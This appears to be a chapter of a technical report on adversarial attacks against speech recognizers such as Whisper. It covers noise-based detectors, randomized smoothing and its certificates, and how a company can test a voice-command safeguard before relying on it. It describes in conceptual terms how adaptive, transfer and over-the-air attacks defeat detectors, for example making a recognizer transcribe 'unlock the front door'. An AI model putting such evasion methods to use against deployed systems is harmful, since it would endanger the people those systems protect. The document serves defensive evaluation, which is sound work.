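The ordinary attack left the speech 19 to 20 decibels above the noise, so defeating PVP alone required only 1 to 2.4 decibels more noise. The combinations forced the attacker to add much more noise, but they were no better at detection when attacked. Entropy at three precisions did no better than chance.

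Pizarro and colleagues argue that the extra noise makes the attack easy to hear. That helps only if someone listens to the audio, and nobody does at a service that processes uploaded files. The attacks also ran for only 1,000 steps, so an attacker who runs more steps may need less noise than the table shows.

The PVP tests didn't include untargeted attacks or the muting attack that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. If muted audio gives an empty transcript at every precision, the transcripts will match, so comparing them won't reveal the attack. As with confidence scores, catching it would then require a separate check for audio that contains speech but yields no words.

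### Honest speech that comes out differently

Noise alone can narrow the gap between the recognizer's top candidates. If a caller on a railway platform says "fifty" and the recognizer scores "fifteen" at 0.52 and "fifty" at 0.45, a filter or a little extra noise can easily reverse their order. The two transcriptions then disagree, as they would for an attacked clip.

A word is worth checking when the transcriptions disagree on it, but a service that treated the disagreement as an attack and blocked the caller would mostly block people with bad connections.

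The second transcription can itself cause the disagreement. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) describes a test that added white noise to clean audiobook speech. The WER rose from 4.72% to 27.73% for the small version of Whisper and from 4.21% to 15.34% for large-v3. The small version's two transcripts must therefore differ by at least 23 words per 100 spoken, even though the audio had not been attacked. A detector that adds noise has to use much less than this, but weaker noise is also less likely to disrupt an attack.

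Changing the precision is gentler, and PVP's scores on unaltered audiobooks were close to 0. One CTC recognizer averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 1.75, and one version of Whisper averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 1.57, apparently in percentage points. Since scores can't be negative, a standard deviation more than ten times the average suggests that most unaltered clips produce no disagreement while a few change a great deal. For example, two clips with a score of 18 and 198 clips with a score of 0 would give almost the same figures as the CTC recognizer's. A normal distribution describes such scores badly, so a team would do better to set the limit by counting how many of its own unaltered clips exceed it.

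One recognizer, the older encoder-decoder trained at FP16, was unstable even on clean speech. It made errors in 32% of sentences at FP16 and 59% at BF16, so the change in precision altered the transcriptions of at least 27% of them. The paper describes such differences as minimal, which is true of the other recognizers tested but not of this one. PVP still had an AUROC of 0.97 on this recognizer, presumably because the transcriptions of attacked clips changed much more than those of clean clips.

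Noise usually changes a few words of a transcription, whereas disrupting a targeted attack on a whole sentence can change most of them. A limit that allows small disagreements would therefore avoid false alarms on many noisy calls and still catch the garage door attack. But it would miss an attack that changes only the dose in a two-minute dictation. Catching that attack requires comparing the transcriptions word by word, which would again flag every uncertain "fifteen".

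### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses many transcripts instead of two. The system makes copies of the recording, adds fresh random noise to each, transcribes them all and combines the results by a vote. A change fitted to one exact waveform affects the final transcript only if it still works in most of the noisy copies.

Researchers first developed smoothing for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so counting votes is easy. Voting on whole sentences is harder. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript got more than one vote.

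They therefore vote on words. A program aligns the transcripts, so that words in the same place line up, and takes the most common entry in each place. Three noisy copies might give:

- take one tablet a day
- take on tablet a day
- take one tablet today

All three transcriptions are different, but the vote gives "take one tablet a day" because each wrong word gets only one vote. If the recognizer makes the same mistake on most copies, the vote keeps the mistake.

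Adding noise also makes the transcription of unmanipulated speech less accurate, so Olivier and Raj use speech-enhancement software to remove some of the noise before transcription. They tested the whole system against adaptive attacks and report that their strongest version resisted every attack that used inaudible noise and failed only under very high distortion. None of the two-reading detectors above did as well, but those attacks and recognizers are from 2021, and the defence multiplies the computation needed for transcription by the number of copies.

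### What a certificate guarantees

Olivier and Raj measured resistance only to the attacks they tried. Smoothing also allows a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, against every change to the waveform up to a certain size, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

To get one for speech, a team picks a sentence $y$ and a limit on how far a transcript may be from it, such as one word error. Each noisy copy is then either close to $y$ or not. Let $p$ be the probability that it is close, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every sample of the waveform. If an attacker changes the recording by $\delta$, this probability can fall, but never below

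$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \|\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_t \delta_t^2}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. The bound reaches one half when the two terms in the bracket are equal, which gives the certified radius:

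$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|$ up to $R$, at least half of the noisy copies still give a transcript close to $y$. If $p$ is one half or less, there is no certificate.

Take a five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second, with the waveform on a scale from −1 to 1. If $\sigma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.01 \times 1.28 = 0.0128$. This is the limit for all 80,000 samples together. Spread evenly, it allows a change of

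$$\frac{0.0128}{\sqrt{80{,}000}} \approx 0.000045$$

per sample, which is 47 decibels below the added noise. An attacker may also put the whole change into a hundredth of a second, or 160 samples. The certificate covers that too, and it then allows about 0.001 per sample, 20 decibels below the noise.

Real attacks are much larger. Olivier and Raj later attacked Whisper at 40 decibels below the speech. If the speech has an average strength of 0.1 on the same scale, such an attack changes each sample by about 0.001 throughout the recording. Its total size is 0.28, or 22 times the certified radius. To certify the recording against it with the same $p$, the team would need $\sigma = 0.22$, which is noise more than twice as strong as the speech, and few transcripts would then stay close to any single one.

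A higher $p$ helps only a little, and establishing it takes many transcriptions. Because $p$ isn't known exactly, the calculation has to use a value that $p$ very probably exceeds. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, allow a 0.1% chance that this value is too high. Under that limit, using $p = 0.9$ would require the transcriptions of at least 99 out of 100 noisy copies to be close to the sentence. These copies also have to be separate from any used to choose the sentence.

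Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies for each certificate. They tested single spoken keywords, which avoids the problem of differing sentences. With the strongest noise they tried, 34 decibels below the speech, the smoothed classifier gave a correct, certified answer for 92.1% of clips. The median radius was 3.2 times $\sigma$, the largest that can be certified with 10,000 copies even when they all agree. That protects against changes 66 decibels below the speech, which is still far quieter than successful attacks. At the speed of the CTC recognizer in the PVP test, transcribing one clip 10,000 times would take about four and a half minutes.

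### Where the noise goes in

A radius also means little unless one knows where in the system the noise was added. Park and colleagues compared adding noise to the waveform with adding it to the log-mel features, a table of the sound's energy by time and frequency that many recognizers compute first. On environmental sounds, 68.4% of clips were correctly recognized and certified with noise in the features, and 65.5% with noise in the waveform. The higher figure covers changes to the features, but an attacker changes the sound, and there is no simple way to say which changes to the sound correspond to those changes in the features.

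Processing the audio after adding noise also affects certification. When the program clipped waveform values to the range −1 to 1, the share of certified keywords fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. The certificates stayed valid, but they applied to the clipping and classifier together, not to the classifier alone, so a team that certifies one version of its software and deploys another has no guarantee.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applies smoothing inside a model that listens and speaks at the same time. During training, the noise depends on the sound at each moment. Such noise can't support a certificate, because an attacker who changes the sound also changes the noise, so the researchers fix the noise for certification. They report proven and measured robustness separately, and the measured robustness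 extends far beyond what they can prove. Smoothing may therefore protect the model much better than the certificates guarantee, but the measured robustness depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

### A certified sentence can be wrong

The certificate covers only whether the output stays close to $y$, not whether $y$ is what the speaker said. If a recognizer writes "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin" in nearly every noisy copy, $p$ is high and the transcript with the wrong drug is certified. A close transcript can also have a different meaning. With one word error allowed, "you should take more than two" counts as close to "you should not take more than two", so the certificate can't rule out the loss of "not". Requiring an exact match would rule it out, but $p$ would be near 0 when 100 noisy copies give 100 different transcripts.

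The certificate also applies to whatever recording the system received. If an attacker has already altered the clip and the alteration survives the random noise, the calculation certifies the attacker's sentence against further changes. In *Position* (2025), Cullen and colleagues criticize how researchers present certificates, partly because users who hear of "guaranteed" robustness may expect more protection than a certificate provides, which can itself create a security risk.

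Some of the same researchers have since used certification to find and correct ordinary errors. In *What Was That Again?*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) certify single words as well as whole sentences. One part of their method tests whether a word belongs in the transcript and whether competing words can be ruled out. A second part ranks the candidate sentences and picks the top one.

The word test "accumulates statistical wealth", a term from tests that work like a series of bets. In a simple version, the program starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it, at even odds, on the word appearing in the next noisy copy. The wealth grows by half if the word appears and falls by half if it doesn't. For a word that appears in no more than half of all copies, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Eight appearances in a row bring the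 wealth to 25.6, so the program can stop and accept the word as one that most copies contain. Showing that the word appears in more than 90% of copies, with the same 5% limit on error, would take at least 29 appearances in a row. Clear words would therefore need few transcriptions, and the program could use the rest for doubtful ones.

Cullen and colleagues tested four recognizer designs and claim a relative reduction in WER of 55% in the best case, which would take a WER of 20% down to 9%. They also report a lower rank correlation between confidence and WER, meaning that confidence followed accuracy more closely. The correlation would be −1 if more confident transcripts always had a lower WER.

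If the gains hold up on other recordings, transcribing many noisy copies would be more useful for estimating transcription quality than as a guarantee against attack. A hospital could accept the certified words and replay the others for the surgeon. It would still have to check doses separately, because a "15" that appears in the transcript of every noisy copy passes the test even if the surgeon said "150".

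## Testing the safeguard before relying on it

Suppose a company wants to let customers unlock doors and make payments by voice. A supplier offers it a safeguard that scores every transcript, lets commands with good scores through and asks the customer to confirm the rest. The supplier says the safeguard caught 99 of 100 attacks in testing. Even if that figure is accurate, the company may learn very little from it, because it depends on which attacks the supplier tried and whether those attacks were designed with the safeguard in mind.

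### What the attacker knows and can do

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, often no experiment could prove a defence's claims wrong.

An attacker might try to make the service transcribe "unlock the front door" when nobody said it, or to stop it from recognizing "lock the front door".

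The company should assume that the attacker knows how the safeguard works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each request meets both conditions. A fixed threshold doesn't, because anyone with an account can submit recordings and note which ones the system asks them to confirm.

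The attacker's abilities include how they can deliver the sound and how much of it they may change. A decibel limit on added noise makes sense if the customer is in the room and might hear it. That limit doesn't cover the regenerated speech of Liao and colleagues, which has no added noise to measure, so the company would need listeners to judge such recordings.

If the house is empty, it makes no sense to limit how much the attacker can alter the audio, but the attacker doesn't need to alter it, because a plain recording of someone saying "unlock the front door" is enough. The safeguard should let this recording through, since the transcript is right and the waveform is unaltered. Only a check on who is giving the command can stop this attack, so the threat model should list it as one the safeguard does not cover.

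### Why a noise test can't replace an attack test

The company needs separate results for ordinary commands, unfamiliar conditions and attacks. Good results with noise say little about attacks because noise is random, while an attacker searches for the most damaging change. For a small change $\delta$ to a waveform of $n$ samples, the recognizer's score for a word changes by about $g \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $g$ lists how strongly each sample affects the score. An attacker can shape $\delta$ to match $g$. With random noise of the same strength, most of the effects cancel out:

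$$\frac{\text{effect of the attack}}{\text{typical effect of noise}} \approx \frac{\|g\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|g\|\,\|\delta\|/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

A five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 80,000 samples, so the attack has about 283 times the effect of equally loud noise. It can therefore do the same damage while being 49 decibels quieter. Real recognizers follow this only roughly. The gap was about 40 decibels for the large Whisper model that Olivier and Raj tested.

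*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared recognizers under 114 conditions, including accents, dinner parties, room echo, sound effects and attacks. The table shows how many percentage points higher the word error rate (WER) was than on clean speech. The averages for ordinary corruption give more weight to errors on recordings that still sound good, so they can be compared only with other figures in that column.

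| Recognizer | Ordinary corruption | Attack fitted to each recording | One attack for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet, transducer | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper large-v2 did best with ordinary corruption but was mediocre against attacks fitted to each recording, and Parakeet was among the worst against those attacks. The large wav2vec 2.0 did worst with ordinary corruption. Rankings were also opposite for fitted attacks and for a single attack used on all recordings. Among the nine English recognizers in the main comparison, wav2vec 2.0 large was the best against fitted attacks and the worst against the single attack, while Whisper base was the reverse.

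These attacks had full access to the recognizer and changed the digital file. The loudest were only 10 decibels below the speech, which anyone would hear. The benchmark also tests recognizers rather than safeguards. But testing a safeguard only on noise also doesn't show how well it handles attacks.

Olivier and Raj compared two recognizers of similar size, the small multilingual Whisper and one trained only on audiobooks. With white noise as strong as the speech, Whisper had a WER of 52.0% and the other recognizer had 89.1%. Under an attack 35 decibels below the speech, Whisper's advantage almost disappeared, with WERs of 75.4% and 75.9%.

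Noise training helps a little against attacks. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of recognizer with and without added noise and echo, then ran 300 targeted attacks on each version. For one encoder-decoder, noise training cut the WER on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5% and the attack success rate from 88.3% to 74.0%. For a wav2vec recognizer and a Transformer, every attack succeeded with or without noise training. Noise robustness and attack robustness are therefore somewhat related, but even the encoder-decoder that improved remained seriously vulnerable.

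The company should also examine the results for each unfamiliar condition separately instead of averaging them. In Shah and colleagues' Spanish tests, Canary had a WER of 3.2% on clean speech, but accents raised it by 205 points. Canary handled most other ordinary corruption well, so a company with few accented speakers in its sample could easily miss this weakness. If the recognizer is an audio language model, the company should also test it with reworded instructions. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists stable behaviour under reworded prompts as a kind of robustness distinct from resistance to noise or attacks.

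### Attacking the recognizer and the safeguard together

An attack on the recognizer alone shows only whether the safeguard stops attackers who don't know it is there. Carlini and colleagues call this test the bare minimum. The safeguard may still fail against attackers who do know about it. *DistriBlock*'s detector, for example, did no better than guessing against a noisier attack that took the detector's score into account.

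Even a test with adaptive attacks can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was temporal dependency, which compares the transcript of part of a recording with the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, and the detector seemed to withstand them. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one attack failed on some recordings even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. An attacker with no limit can always replace the recording with another, so they concluded that the test was faulty. They wrote their own attack,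 designed to make the recognizer transcribe the full recording as the target sentence and the first quarter, half and three quarters as the beginning of that sentence. It fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. The median peak change was 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector, an increase of about one decibel.

They also defeated an image classifier that took a vote among three networks of different numerical precision. Attacking the average of the networks' outputs reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.5%. Six years later, Precision-Varying Prediction applied a similar defense to speech, and attacking the average worked again.

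The pattern is older than these thirteen defences and has continued since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated ten detection methods in 2017 and seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference. It finds that no current defence is both practical at scale and reliably robust against the attacks that deployed systems face, so a supplier who claims to have one should have unusually good evidence.

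### Signs of a weak attack

An attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because someone ran the attack badly. Tramèr and colleagues show how much the quality of the attack can matter, using another defence for images. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points and then switching to another method reduced it to 0%.

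A similar gap appears in speech. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) attacked the smallest Whisper model with a single-step method. When the added noise was about 35 decibels below the speech, the WER rose only from 5.60% to 5.66%. Olivier and Raj used 200 steps at the same noise level on the same size of model, and the WER rose from 5.8% to 103%. The noise levels may not match exactly, because the single-step attack altered the spectrogram instead of the waveform, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

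Aravindhan G and colleagues also used a multi-step attack on a newer recognizer, Distil-Whisper large-v3, and changed "open YouTube" to "uninstall YouTube". The single-step attack had barely affected this recognizer at low noise levels. A supplier who reported only the single-step result would have made the recognizer look safe.

The company should ask for the attack's settings and look for these signs, most of which come from Carlini and colleagues:

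- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.
- It succeeds less often when it may change more.
- Doubling the number of steps makes it succeed more often, so the search stopped too early.
- Random noise, or an attack without access to the system's internals, works better than one with full access.
- An attack designed around the safeguard does no better than one that ignores it.

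The adaptive attacks against *DistriBlock* and Precision-Varying Prediction ran for only 1,000 steps, so the doubling test is worth running on them. If the safeguard uses random noise, the tester should first hold the noise constant and check that the attack works, then restore the randomness.

The company should also count a recording as broken if any of the attacks works on it. Two attacks that each succeed on 40 of 100 recordings may together break as many as 80. Passing all these checks doesn't prove the safeguard works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist.

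### Attacks from other models and through the air

Many companies take a public recognizer, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested how much this protects them from attacks. They prepared untargeted attacks on the public versions of four recognizers, including Whisper large-v3-turbo, and applied them to versions further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, without ever querying those private versions. The changes to the audio were at least 27 decibels below the speech, yet the average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The recognizers remained vulnerable even after further training on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

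Nafez and colleagues included attacks made on the public recognizer in the private one's training and made other changes, which together reduced the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%. But an early version gave only limited protection against an attacker who used the same method to train a similar recognizer on other data and prepared the attack on that. They then added training against such attackers, which somewhat weakened protection against attacks prepared on the public recognizer.

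A transfer test should therefore use both the public recognizer and a copy built with the company's own method. The figures above are for errors of any kind, most of which would not unlock a door, so the company has to repeat the test with the commands an attacker would want.

The playback test by Sadasivan and colleagues showed that attacks need to be prepared specifically for playing through the air. If a supplier plays ordinary digital attacks through a loudspeaker and they fail, the result mostly reflects the effect of the loudspeaker, not the strength of the safeguard. The supplier has to test the device it plans to sell with attacks prepared for playback, in several rooms and at several distances.

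### Counting opened doors

The company wants to know how often an attack unlocks a door, which it can't calculate from separate results for the recognizer and the safeguard. Suppose the recognizer transcribes the attacker's command in 60 of 100 altered recordings, and the safeguard flags 70 of the 100. If the flags cover all 40 failed attacks and only 30 of the successful ones, 30 attacks get through, rather than the 18 estimated by multiplying 60% by the 30% that the safeguard missed. Failed attacks may well be easier to detect, since they often leave garbled text.

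The confirmation step after a flag can also fail. If customers approve 3 of the 30 flagged commands by mistake, the number of opened doors rises to 33. A spoken confirmation could be worse, because the loudspeaker that plays the attack can also play "yes". Asking customers to tap in their app avoids this, but people who see many needless requests may tap without reading. The company should test the confirmation step with real customers and with the number of false alarms it expects in use.

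Refusing a command can also do harm. An attack that makes the service reject every real request stops the customer from locking up, even though it doesn't open any doors for the attacker.

### How many attacks to try

Even a perfect result on 100 attacks leaves room for a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of catching all $n$ attacks is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

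$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a safeguard catches all 100 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The supplier's result of 99 out of 100 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 4.7%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1%, the safeguard has to catch 300 attacks out of 300. For 0.1%, it has to catch every one of about 3,000.

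The trials also have to be varied. A hundred recordings of the same five speakers, all altered to produce the same sentence, provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The result also applies only to the kind of attack tested, so catching 300 digital attacks doesn't establish a limit on the miss rate for attacks played aloud in a kitchen.

A low miss rate may not protect the company if attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 78%. An attacker with a copy of the whole system can improve these odds by testing recordings privately and submitting only one that passes.

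### The company's acceptance table

In this invented example, the company sets its limits before it sees any results. The percentages are the highest true rates the company will accept, at 95% confidence. "Carried out" means the command passed the score check and the service acted on it without asking.

| Test | Required | Result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | No wrong door or payment command carried out in 3,000 (0.1%) | 0 | Doors would open through recognition errors alone |
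| False alarms | At most 45 needless requests to confirm in 3,000 correct commands (2%) | 31 | Customers would start tapping without reading |
| Each unfamiliar noise and accent | No wrong command carried out in 300 (1%) | 0, but 5 with a television on | The threshold doesn't hold in that condition |
| Attack with no limit on the change | 100 of 100 pass the score check | 100 | The attack is faulty and has to be fixed before any further attack tests |
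| Attack on recognizer and safeguard, full knowledge, 30 dB below the speech | None of 300 carried out (1%) | 171 | The score can't authorize a door or payment by itself |
| Attack prepared on the public recognizer | None of 300 carried out (1%) | 0 | Anyone could prepare an attack without access to the service |
| Attack prepared on a similar private copy | None of 300 carried out (1%) | 12 | Keeping the recognizer private doesn't protect it |
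| Attack prepared for playback, several rooms | None of 300 carried out (1%) | 9 | A video playing in the room could open the door |
| Muting attack | The service reports a problem in all 300 cases (1%) | 300 | A door could stay unlocked without the customer noticing |
| Confirmation by tap | None of 60 customers approves a command they didn't give (5%) | 0 | Asking the customer wouldn't stop the attack |

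The company rejects the safeguard as the only protection for doors and payments, and requires a tap for those commands whatever the score. It accepts the safeguard for music and lights, where a wrong command is merely annoying.
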